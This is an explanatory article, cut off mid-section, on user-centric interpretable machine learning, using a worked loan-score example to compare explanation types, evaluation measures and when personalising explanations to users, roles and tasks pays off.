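# User-Centric Interpretable Machine Learning: Why Explanation Needs Vary with Task, User and Cognitive Style

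## What makes a machine-learning model interpretable to someone?

Interpretable machine learning is a field of computer science concerned with making predictive models understandable to people. Much of this research is also called explainable AI, or XAI. A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer derives from past data. It takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay. Researchers who take a user-centric approach start by asking who needs to understand the model and for what purpose.

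People want a model's predictions explained when accuracy doesn't capture everything they care about. A lender can measure how accurately a credit model predicts defaults more easily than how fairly it treats applicants, so someone has to examine how the model reaches its predictions to judge its fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, attribute the demand for interpretability to cases like this, where a problem's formal statement leaves out part of what people want. They add that many systems need no explanation. Machines that sort mail by postal code, for example, run without one because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the machines work.

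Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, in terms that people can understand. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, includes two narrower definitions. One requires that a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the other that a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. A person can have either ability without the other. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties the degree of interpretability to the capacity of "a given person", so the same model could be clear to one person and opaque to another.

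### Readable models and added explanations

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one line of arithmetic,

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments,

and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. This model is readable in itself. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the word simulatability for the property: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Short lists of if-then rules have it too. So do small decision trees, which lead from one yes-or-no question to the next until they reach a prediction, and sparse scores, which add up only a few weighted inputs.

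Whether these models are readable depends mostly on their size. Lipton argued that no linear score, rule system or tree is interpretable by nature, and that a very large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives a tree of up to five layers as an example of a readable explanation and a tree with more than twenty nested branches as an unreadable one. If the lender gave the loan score 300 inputs, each weight would still have a plain meaning, but no applicant could keep them all in mind.

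Many models, such as neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of trees, put their inputs through too many steps for anyone to follow, so developers use a second procedure to explain the model afterwards. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. It only approximates the model, whereas a readable model is its own exact explanation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that a post-hoc explanation may not match how the model made its decision.

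Organisations accept the approximation partly for accuracy, and partly because opaque models need less manual work and often come ready-made. But opaque models are not always more accurate. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that readable models can match them in many settings, especially on well-structured data with meaningful inputs. There are also more readable models to choose from than there used to be. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, the best performers were explainable boosting machines, which add up learned curves for the separate inputs, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For sorting cases into two classes, as the lender does, no method won consistently. Billa and colleagues judged readability by stand-ins, such as the size of a tree, rather than by asking people,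 on the ground that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across such different kinds of model.

### One refusal, explained four ways

An applicant earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 8 − 6 = 2, and the lender refuses her.

A feature-based explanation shows how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. In the simplest case, these amounts come directly from the model's formula, which might show that income added 8 points and missed payments took away 6. An opaque model has no such formula, so LIME and SHAP are commonly used to estimate the amounts. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced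 in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts at the model's average prediction and fills in the facts of the case one at a time, noting how far each fact moves the prediction. It then averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

For a linear score with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the lender's average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, the average score is 7. The refused applicant's income then contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and her missed payments contribute −3 × (2 − 1) = −3, which lowers the score from 7 to 2. Her income added 8 points in the simple version but subtracts 2 here, because the simple version measures from zero and SHAP measures from the average applicant. Both breakdowns are correct, but a reader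 who does not know which one they are looking at can easily misjudge whether her income was a problem.

A rule-based explanation gives if-then conditions that lead to the prediction. One such rule here is "if missed payments are two or more and income is below 55,000, then refuse." Rules from real systems are harder to read. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, showed its experts a credit rule with five conditions, the first being a checking account at or below 0.16. Anyone can follow the if-then form, but 0.16 means nothing to a reader who does not know the scale. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, reports that researchers had tested rule-based explanations less than feature-based and example-based ones.

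An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes. The lender might show the applicant that it refused two earlier applicants with two missed payments each, whose incomes were 42,000 and 38,000, and approved a third with one missed payment and an income of 45,000. She has to work out what separates the approved case from the refused ones. She could well conclude, wrongly, that only missed payments matter, when someone with two missed payments and an income of 60,000 scores 6 and gets the loan.

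A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. If the applicant had missed one fewer payment, she would have scored 8 − 3 = 5 and the lender would have approved her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and illustrated it with a refused loan. They favoured it because it describes how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic, so a company can supply it even for a model that nobody can read. More than one counterfactual can be true at once, and an income of 55,000 would also have brought this applicant's score to 5. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change as the ideal in theory, but they accept that several different counterfactuals may be more useful, and that it matters whether the person can change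 the fact in question. This applicant might find a better-paid job, for example, but she cannot undo a missed payment.

All four of these explanations are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the loan score, this could be the formula itself or an equivalent statement that an applicant with a clean record needs an income of 25,000 and that every missed payment raises this by 15,000. Liao and Varshney describe the usual approach for an opaque model, which is to train a small decision tree or rule set to imitate it and then show people the imitation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a person who wants a justification for one decision needs a local explanation, while a person looking for bias or scientific insight needs a global one. One kind cannot replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, inputs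 that matter across the whole model may not matter near one case, and vice versa.

### What the studies measure

Whether any of these explanations works depends on the people using it, and researchers have framed this question in several ways. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and grouped their measures into trust, understanding, usability (such as workload and satisfaction) and the joint performance of people and AI.

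Subjective understanding is how well people say they understand a model. Researchers measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Objective understanding is how well people answer questions about the model that have correct answers. The two can differ. In an experiment in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), explanations changed how predictable users found a system but not how often they predicted it correctly.

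The most common objective test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a given case. If a lender's model approves an applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed two payments, the correct prediction is approval, even if the applicant later defaults. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the model's output, then says what change to the case would produce a different output. Rong and colleagues also list easier questions, such as which inputs the model uses at all, or whether raising one of them raises the prediction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes understanding how the model behaves from being able to read the explanation itself, which is tested separately. Someone may be able to read a bar marked "missed payments: −3" but not to predict the model's output for the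 next applicant.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation in an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 participants jagged curves, each with a highlighted region that resembled a feature-based explanation, and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each curve. The correct class depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The group whose highlights were fully correct averaged 69%, with some people doing very well and others staying near chance.

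Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the rule. In the group with correct highlights, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two found no pattern. Baer and colleagues allow that some of this may come from the difficulty of putting a shape into words, but it can also happen with a rule that is easy to put into words, such as the loan score. If a test contains only applicants who earn between 40,000 and 50,000, everyone with at most one missed payment scores 5 or more, and everyone with two or more scores 4 or less. A participant who ignores income and refuses anyone with two or more missed payments will get every case right. Her forward simulation is perfect even though her account of the model is wrong, and her mistake would show only when the test included a richer applicant with two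 missed payments.

The refused applicant can fail in the opposite direction. After reading her counterfactual, she reports that she understands the decision, and she can say correctly what would have changed it. Her brother earns 30,000 and has missed one payment. She predicts that he will get the loan, because one missed payment would have been fine in her case, but he scores 3 and is refused. She does well on subjective understanding and on counterfactual simulation of her own case, but fails at forward simulation.

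Other measures concern what people do with a model's advice. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that turn out right, judged by real outcomes such as whether a borrower repaid. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Nearly all of them used a multi-step procedure, which lets researchers compare a person's own judgment with their decision after the advice. Without that comparison, agreement is hard to interpret, since a person who agrees with the model may have thought the same all along.

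These measures need to be separated, as an example shows. Suppose two loan officers see the same ten applicants, and the model's score is right about eight of them. The first officer knows the formula and always follows it. She would pass any forward simulation test, and her decision accuracy is 80%, but she accepts both of the model's mistakes, which is as much over-reliance as the ten cases allow. The second officer catches both mistakes but also overrules four correct recommendations. He shows no over-reliance but considerable under-reliance, and only six of his ten decisions are right. A study would favour the first officer if it reported only accuracy, and the second if it reported only over-reliance. Studies often report only some of these measures. The healthcare review lists 23 studies that measured how well people did the task with the system, and two that measured reliance.

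Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and they stress that a person may rely on a system without trusting it much. Researchers do not always separate the two. Rong and colleagues found that some measured trust with questionnaires, while others inferred it from how often people agreed with the model. These methods could give opposite results for the first loan officer. If her manager requires her to follow the score, she may report little trust in it on the questionnaire but still agree with it every time.

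## Why would interpretability depend on the individual?

The argument for user-centric interpretability has four steps. Whether someone understands an explanation depends on the person as well as the explanation. People differ in what they know, what they want to find out and how they take in information. The same explanation will therefore leave some people with a better understanding than others. So developers should fit explanations to individuals. The first three steps are fairly safe, but the fourth follows only if different people do best with different explanations.

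In research on ordinary conversation, the psychologist Denis Hilton wrote in 1990 that "to explain" is a three-place predicate: "Someone explains something to someone" (quoted in Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's *Explainable AI*, 2017). *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) builds on the same idea, defining explainability as the process of reaching understanding by reasoning about transparent information on a model, where that information suits the person's background knowledge. A drawing of a small decision tree meets this definition only for someone who can follow its branches and knows what its inputs mean. If the lender's tree began with "DTI above 0.4?", a loan officer would recognise the ratio of debts to income, but many applicants would be unable to follow the first branch.

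Understanding depends on the person, but it can still be tested objectively. Some readers understand a Portuguese sentence and others don't, and anyone who knows the language can check whether a given reader does by asking her to translate it. Forward simulation works the same way, since each person's predictions about the model are right or wrong. The refused applicant who expected her brother to get the loan was wrong about the model, however clear her explanation seemed to her. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, distinguish comprehensibility, which is how far an explanation helps a person perform a task, from plausibility, which is how far the person accepts it. They add that a person's preferences may strongly affect plausibility without affecting comprehensibility.

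For the second step, Schneider and Handali list the information a system might need about its reader: prior knowledge, decision information, preferences and the purpose of the explanation. Prior knowledge covers both machine learning and the subject of the decision. Decision information is what the person would look at if she made the decision herself, and two doctors with the same training may rely on different symptoms. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) adds circumstances that have little to do with the explanation itself. A doctor may read a predicted diagnosis differently if she has just treated a patient with similar symptoms, or if her colleagues disagree with the prediction. Some of these differences last for years and others for an afternoon, so a system that fitted its explanations to the reader would have to keep its information about her up to date.

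An experiment with a tutoring program illustrates the third step. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, describes software that teaches students an algorithm and gives them hints when it predicts that they are not learning well. One group of students could open explanations of why and how the program had chosen each hint, and another group could not. Among students who read well, those with access to the explanations reported less confusion about the hints than those without. Among weaker readers, those with access reported more confusion, probably because the explanations contained a lot of text.

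### How the argument developed

In 2017, researchers began to complain that their field was neglecting users. In *Explain to whom?*, Kirsch (2017) observed that people who propose methods for making AI understandable usually neither involve nor mention users. She concluded that any evaluation of explanations must include some form of user testing.

Miller and colleagues made a similar complaint. They took the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Only one of the 17 had based its method on research into how people explain things, and only four had evaluated their work with data on human behaviour. They called the count illustrative, and it is too small to measure the field. They concluded that most AI researchers were building "explanatory agents for ourselves, rather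 than for the intended users". They proposed borrowing from psychology, philosophy and cognitive science, which mostly describe what people have in common. Their argument therefore supports designing for users but gives no particular reason to design for each user separately.

Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, argued that a single explanation meant to serve every purpose would overwhelm people, and that developers, subject experts and lay users should each get an explanation suited to their group. Schneider and Handali (2019) went further, defining personalised explanations as those tailored to individuals using data about them. They name three properties of an explanation that a system could adjust: its complexity, for instance by shortening a rule; which information comes first, such as cases of children for a paediatrician; and its presentation, for instance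 by changing numbers to colours or logic to plain language.

Schneider and Handali also describe possible drawbacks of personalising explanations. Users may have to answer questions about themselves, and some of the data, such as a measure of intelligence, would be sensitive. Personalising can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. In their example, a model recognises a bird mainly by its body, but the explanation highlights the head because the user pays attention to heads. The user might find this explanation easier to follow but be misled about how the model recognised the bird. The lender can avoid this problem by choosing among true statements. Either an income of 55,000 or one fewer missed payment would have got the applicant her loan, so the lender can mention the one she cares about without misdescribing the score.

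Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) used "user-centric" in a different sense in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. They reviewed theories of how people should reason and of the errors they make, including biases that most people share, and linked each to a kind of explanation that might help. Confirmation bias, for instance, is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. A doctor who has settled on a rare disease too early might reconsider if the system showed her how rare it is. Wang and colleagues used their framework to design a diagnostic tool for intensive care with 14 clinicians. This showed that designers can use the framework, but they did not compare different explanations for different clinicians.

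Conati and colleagues argued in 2022 for fitting explanations to the individual user. They pointed to findings that people do not always want explanations or benefit from them, even when they use the same system for the same task. They proposed a loop in which a system observes its user, infers the user's relevant characteristics and decides whether and how to explain itself. Some of these characteristics are lasting, such as personality and reading ability, while others, such as attention, are temporary. They acknowledged that researchers still largely did not know which characteristics matter.

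### The research programme since then

Much of this work first appeared at workshops. Kirsch presented her paper at one in Bari in 2017, Miller gave an invited talk at *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), and Ribera and Lapedriza presented theirs at a workshop in Los Angeles in 2019. By 2021, Liao and Varshney were describing a research community devoted to human-centred explainable AI, which draws on psychology and design as well as computer science. Conati's group at the University of British Columbia and Verbert's at KU Leuven measure users' traits and test whether these change the effect of explanations. At Bielefeld University, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues work on systems that adapt an explanation during a dialogue. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, proposed treating explanations as teaching and judging them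 by what people learn. In 2025, a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, addressed the lack of common methods. Daly, Stumpf and Teso, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on the seminar's work towards experiment designs that different teams can reuse.

Personalised explanations have been slow to develop. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) repeated Schneider and Handali's finding that they were generally absent from the literature. Five years later, an expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) still called personalisation "virtually non-existent" and said he could perhaps change a colour in a plot. Language models have since made it much easier to rewrite an explanation for a particular reader. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to put a technical explanation into words, checks the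 text in further steps, and uses the reader's feedback to change the next version. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, reordered the sentences to suit each reader without changing their wording. Another expert in the 2025 interviews raised a problem that better writing does not solve: "the AI doesn't really know what my knowledge level is".

### When fitting explanations to people pays

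Suppose the lender's readers fall into two equal groups. Each reader gets either rules or examples, then takes the same test of objective understanding, scored out of 100. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, rules | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| First case, examples | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Second case, rules | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Second case, examples | 60 | 70 | 65 |

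In the first case, the first three steps of the argument hold. The groups differ, and group A understands better than group B with either explanation. But the lender should give everyone rules, because rules are best for both groups. In the second case, group A does best with rules and group B with examples. The fourth step of the argument requires this pattern, which is called a crossover interaction.

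A simple formula gives the most that personalising could add:

gain = average of each person's best score − best average score of any single explanation

In the first case, matching each person to their best explanation gives an average score of (80 + 70) / 2 = 75. Giving everyone rules also averages 75, so the gain from matching is 0. In the second case, matching again averages 75, but either explanation alone averages 65, so the gain is 10. The gain can never be negative, and it is zero whenever one explanation is best, or tied for best, for every person.

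Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) found that people judged the results of the same web search queries very differently, so a search engine that tailored its results to each person could have done much better than one that gave everyone the same list. They called this gap the potential for personalization. The finding does not carry over directly to explanations, because searchers decide for themselves which results are relevant, while a test of objective understanding has the same correct answers for everyone.

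A closer precedent comes from education, where many teachers believe that pupils learn best when lessons match their learning style. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what evidence for this would require. Researchers would have to sort learners by style, randomly assign those within each style to different methods, and give everyone the same test. The best method for one style would then have to differ from the best method for another. An interaction without this crossover is not enough. If rules beat examples by 20 points in group A and by 2 points in group B, the groups respond differently, but both should still get rules. A crossover can occur even if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other.

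Pashler and colleagues searched the literature and found plenty of evidence that people have preferences about how to learn, but virtually no evidence of the required crossover. They stressed that many versions of the idea had never been properly tested, so their review does not show that all of them are false. They did accept that the best way to teach someone depends on what she already knows.

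Pashler and colleagues allow for one exception. Suppose an explanation raises group A's score from 60 to 80 but leaves group B's at 70. Going by test scores alone, the lender can give it to everyone. But if the lender values the time spent reading it at 5 points, group A still gains 15 points while group B drops from 70 to 65. Subtracting the reading time therefore produces a crossover, because group A is better off with the explanation and group B is better off without it.

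The results from the tutoring program also fit the pattern, but they concern whether to explain at all. Conati and colleagues found a reversal in learning as well as in confusion. Students low in conscientiousness, the tendency to follow rules and instructions, learned more with the explanations than without, while highly conscientious students learned less. If these results hold up, they are a reason to encourage only some students to open the explanations, but they don't show that different students need different explanations. Conati and colleagues suggest giving weaker readers less text and more figures, but strong readers might also do better with that version, in which case everyone should get it.

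Even with a crossover, the system has to identify each reader's group. Suppose that in the second case it does so correctly 70% of the time. Group A then averages 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, and group B averages 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64. The overall average is 69, so the lender gains only 4 of the 10 points that perfect matching would add. Matching can also lower the average. If 90% of readers belonged to group A, giving everyone rules would average 77 and perfect matching 79, but matching with 70% accuracy would average only 73. The lender would have to identify more than 90% of readers correctly for matching to do better than giving everyone rules.

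The lender might do better to show rules and examples together. In the formula, the combination counts as one more explanation that everyone could get. If it scored 76 in group A and 66 in group B, it would average 71 across two equal groups, which is more than matching achieves when it is 70% accurate. But the combination could do worse than either part alone, especially for people who struggle with long texts, so the lender would have to test it.

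Researchers who measure the gain from matching explanations to individuals have to guard against chance. If rules and examples work equally well for everyone, and each person answers ten questions with each and has a 70% chance of getting any question right, most people will still score higher with one explanation by luck. The average of their higher scores will be about 78%, an apparent gain of 8 points when the true gain is zero. To avoid this, researchers can choose each person's explanation using one set of data and measure understanding with another. Munduku did this by drawing up each reader's profile from earlier writing before the test began. Munduku also gave readers explanations arranged for somebody else. This comparison matters because a rearranged explanation could be better for everyone, not just the person it was meant for.

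### Simple models, shared habits and groups

Some researchers doubt that designers should start with an opaque model and add explanations. Ribera and Lapedriza report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations prolong the harm bad systems do, because they work rather like a disclaimer. If the lender used a short score that everyone could follow, the explanation would need little personalising. Kaur and colleagues cite evidence that people without technical training find readable models easier to understand when these have fewer inputs, which suggests that simplicity helps a broad range of people. But people still need the right knowledge to understand a simple model. An applicant may be able to do the lender's arithmetic and still not know whether a payment that arrived two days late counts as missed.

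Lay users may also be more alike than the argument assumes. Miller and colleagues summarise research showing that people generally prefer explanations that cite few causes, account for many events and agree with what they already know. People also tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes instead of a complete list. If most readers share these habits, one well-made explanation could be close to the best for all of them. A more recent experiment by Nimmo and colleagues is consistent with this, as few of the individual characteristics they examined were related to actual understanding. However, even if everyone wants an explanation that agrees with what they know, people know different things, so a single rule for writing explanations could produce different texts for different people.

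Ribera and Lapedriza divide users into only three groups, and a finer division may not be needed. Suppose a lender can offer a feature-based explanation or a counterfactual one and has four readers. One loan officer scores 90 with the feature-based explanation and 60 with the counterfactual, and another scores 80 and 70. One applicant scores 40 and 80, and another scores 70 and 60. If everyone gets the feature-based explanation, the average is 70. If the officers get that one and the applicants get the counterfactual, the average rises to 77.5. Choosing the best explanation for each person raises it only to 80. The lender already knows who its officers are, so it can gain the first 7.5 points with almost no effort, but to gain the last 2.5 it must work out which explanation suits each applicant. If it chose correctly only 70% of the time, the applicants would average 67.5, which is less than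 the 70 they would average if both got the counterfactual.

If applicants differed more from one another than from loan officers, most of the gain would come from fitting explanations to individuals. Schneider and Handali call categories such as expert and non-expert a crude form of personalisation, because expertise has several dimensions and a person can be high on one and low on another. For example, an accountant who applies for a loan is a lay user of the lender's model but reads financial ratios as easily as the officer who handles her case.

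Grouping people by role also mixes differences between people with differences between their questions. A loan officer who judges many applications needs to predict scores in general, while a refused applicant needs to know what would change one decision. If the officer were refused a loan herself, she would ask the applicant's question, even though her knowledge and habits of thought had not changed.

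## How do explanation needs change with the task and the person's role?

The refused applicant could want an explanation for at least two reasons. If she hopes to get a loan next year, she needs to know which facts she can change, and "an income of 55,000" is a useful answer. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know which facts the lender relied on, so that she can check them. Suppose the lender recorded an on-time payment as missed. Her correct score is 5 and she should have got the loan, but an explanation that mentions only her income would not lead her to the mistake.

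The lender's staff need different explanations. An officer deciding a borderline case wants to know what the score leaves out. It ignores savings, for instance, so she might overrule it for someone with a large deposit. A developer debugging the model has to look across many cases, because a single wrong refusal doesn't show whether the cause was a typing error or a fault that marks every payment from one bank as missed. A trainee who wants to learn about lending needs to know whether the pattern in the score holds in the real world. She can learn from the weight of −3 that missed payments count against applicants, but not whether helping someone avoid a missed payment would make him more likely to repay.

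Auditors have stricter requirements. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that someone who checks compliance or investigates an accident needs an explanation taken from the process that produced the decision, and often an account of how the training data shaped the model. They imagine an image recognition system on a military machine that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the decision would help investigators understand this error, but they would have to examine the system's training to guess where it will err again.

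For everyday use, Sheh and Monteath ask for much less. If a service robot takes a surprising route, they think it may be better to give the user an explanation she is likely to accept than the true one, as long as it fits what she will see the robot do. They argue this from examples and did not test it on anyone. Their argument also assumes that people keep to one purpose. An applicant may be content with a plausible story instead of the real reason, but it becomes useless to her if she decides to contest the refusal.

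### Roles, knowledge and goals

Many researchers have sorted explanation needs by role. Tomsett and colleagues (2018) proposed six roles. Creators build the model, operators work with it directly, executors act on its output, and examiners audit it. Decision subjects are the people whom the decisions affect, and data subjects are the people whose data was used to train the model. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reviewed this and similar schemes, in which a person's role largely determines what they need. Under these schemes, creators want detail on single inputs and cases, operators want ways to monitor performance, and executors want grounds for confidence.

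A doctor who acts on a model's predicted diagnoses is an executor, so she needs to know whether she can rely on them. The hospital can infer this from her role without asking her. But Suresh and colleagues point out that her patient is also an executor, since he decides whether to go ahead with the treatment, and he would need a different explanation because he knows less medicine. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the scheme also counts the patient as a decision subject, and most such schemes let one person hold several roles. Roles are less useful when two doctors do the same job but know different things, or when one doctor's needs change during the day.

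Suresh and colleagues describe what a person knows separately from what she needs. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal, which comes from study; instrumental, which comes from using tools; and personal, which comes from experience and includes a person's values. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (here medicine) or the milieu, meaning the surroundings, from the doctor's office to the wider society. The doctor has formal knowledge of medicine from her training and personal knowledge from the patients she remembers. She may know no machine-learning theory, but her years with other clinical devices still help. In interviews that Suresh and colleagues cite, medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI, yet they already understood that a model's output would be imperfect and could list cases to test it on. Classifying them by role or on a scale from novice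 to expert would miss this mix of knowledge and gaps.

Needs have three levels in this account. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below them are seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, working out how to use its output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data are used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. At the bottom are immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. For the doctor, a working day might look like this:

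| What she is doing | Her objective | What she needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a treatment | Decide how much weight to give the prediction | Whether this prediction is reliable, and where the model tends to fail |
| Talking to the patient | Justify the decision | Which clinical facts the model used |
| Reporting an odd result | Help improve the model | Whether the model reasoned wrongly |
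| Reading up on the disease | Learn about medicine | How each factor affects the prediction |

The doctor could remain an executor all day, so her role would not distinguish these needs. People in different roles can also share a need. A patient who contests the diagnosis has to judge whether the prediction was reliable, as the doctor did, though he would want an explanation that assumes less medical knowledge. The doctor may also be the best person to spot a fault in the model, a task that role-based schemes tend to assign to developers.

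Adding the milieu is more debatable. Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation of a lender's model incomplete if it left out why groups of applicants have different records, for example because of redlining (refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods). An auditor looking for discrimination may well need that history. But it is a fact about society that no procedure could extract from the model, and a loan officer with ten applications to review may not want it in every explanation.

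Suresh and colleagues tested their vocabulary by coding 58 papers, each read by at least two of them, and found every category in more than one paper. Debugging and justifying an action each came up in 21 papers, contesting a decision in 7 and the use of personal data in 6, so researchers had written much less about the needs of people affected by a system's decisions. This shows that the vocabulary covers the literature, but Suresh and colleagues did not test whether it helps designers produce better explanations. They also give no rule for choosing an explanation based on a person's knowledge and objective. They say a counterfactual might or might not suit someone looking for discrimination, depending on what she knows and why she is looking. So the hospital would have to ask each doctor more questions than if it went by role alone, and would still have to choose the explanation itself.

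### Asking people what they need

One way to find out what people need is to collect their questions. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan et al., 2021) traces this approach to 2009, when Lim and Dey surveyed what people asked about context-aware systems, which adapt to their surroundings, and sorted the questions into types such as why, why not, what if and how to. In 2020 Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of questions that users may ask about an AI system, and linked the questions to kinds of explanation and these to algorithms that produce them. For instance, a loan applicant's question "Why did you refuse me?" might lead to a feature-based explanation, and "What would get me the loan?" to a counterfactual.

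Liao and colleagues used the list in a study with 20 user interface designers, who know a good deal about users but are not the users themselves. Jin and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, object that the study gave no evidence that the recommended explanations answer the questions. The objection is fair, because an applicant who asks why and gets a SHAP breakdown, the recommended kind of answer, may still misjudge how her income affected the decision.

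In 2019, Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 adults in Greater Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI, for about 67 minutes each. Participants considered four imagined tasks: pricing their house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying birds for an exam with a recognition tool. For each task, the researchers named a goal, such as looking for bias, and asked participants to pick and rank cards that would help with that goal. The cards covered 12 forms of explanation. Eight were feature-based, example-based or rule-based, and four gave context, such as the model's accuracy or a description of its training data.

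The interviews produced 248 sets of choices, which Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, analysed further. Feature attributions, which show how much each input mattered, had the widest use. Participants picked them more than half the time for 8 of the 11 goals, whereas rules and counterfactuals suited only a few. From the choices and the interviews together, Jin and colleagues matched forms to goals roughly as follows:

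| Goal | Forms that suited it |
|---|---|
| Check a decision | Feature attributions, similar cases |
| Improve one's own outcome | Counterfactuals, curves showing how one input changes the prediction |
| Look for bias | The same curves, typical cases |
| Tell similar cases apart | Counterfactuals, decision trees |
| Learn, write a report or explain to others | Rules |

The same form of explanation could serve different goals in different tasks. Participants used counterfactuals to see how to raise the price or lower the risk with the house and diabetes tools, and to tell two species apart with the bird tool. The situation also affected whether people wanted an explanation at all. Most wanted one when the AI disagreed with them, but when it agreed, some were satisfied with the prediction alone. The usual explanations also did not cover every need. To judge whether the car was safe, participants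 mostly asked how it had performed in tests, especially in extreme conditions. One participant said information would not help and that only riding in the car would.

These results reflect what participants expected to find useful. The cards held made-up content, and the study did not test whether the explanations participants chose would have helped them. Some participants also misread the cards. Only seven clearly understood that a "typical" case represents a whole class, and others took it for a case similar to their own. Jin and colleagues asked about safety only in the car task, and about learning, writing reports and telling similar cases apart only in the bird task. The preference for rules in writing reports might therefore come from the goal or from the bird task.

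In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2027; released ahead of publication in November 2026), Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues tried a method that needs neither a prototype nor an interviewer. A use case table lists, step by step, what a user does and how the program responds, and a software team can write one before the program exists. The researchers gave 13 employees of an electricity grid company twelve such tables and asked them to note where they would want an explanation. Six tables described Envilio, a program for designing grids, and six described Microsoft Teams. In 40 to 50 minutes, the employees noted 153 needs, or about 12 each. Earlier studies, with other participants, had obtained about 12 per person from interviews, 5 to 10 from focus groups and 2 from an online survey.

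The same 13 people noted 105 needs for the grid program and only 48 for Teams, although the Teams tables had more steps (76 against 67). The mix of needs changed much less. Questions about what the system does made up 45% of the needs for the grid program and 42% for Teams, and those about how to operate it made up 33% and 35%. Questions about specialist terms and other domain knowledge rose from 10% for Teams to 17% for the grid program. Burgath and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity, rather than the task, could explain the gap, since the employees had long worked with Teams while the company was still introducing the grid program. They also studied ordinary workplace software, where many questions concern which button to press, and they do not yet know whether the needs people noted on paper would arise when they use the software.

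### The same explanation in different tasks

People may ask for different things in different tasks and still do best with the same explanation. Testing this requires keeping the explanation the same while changing the task. Cau and Spano (2025) partly did this in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* by combining data from two of their own online experiments. In one, 146 people each judged eight loan applications. In the other, 96 different people each judged ten job applications. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Participants were also randomly assigned to see either a local, feature-based explanation or what Cau and Spano call a model-centric one, meant to describe the model more generally.

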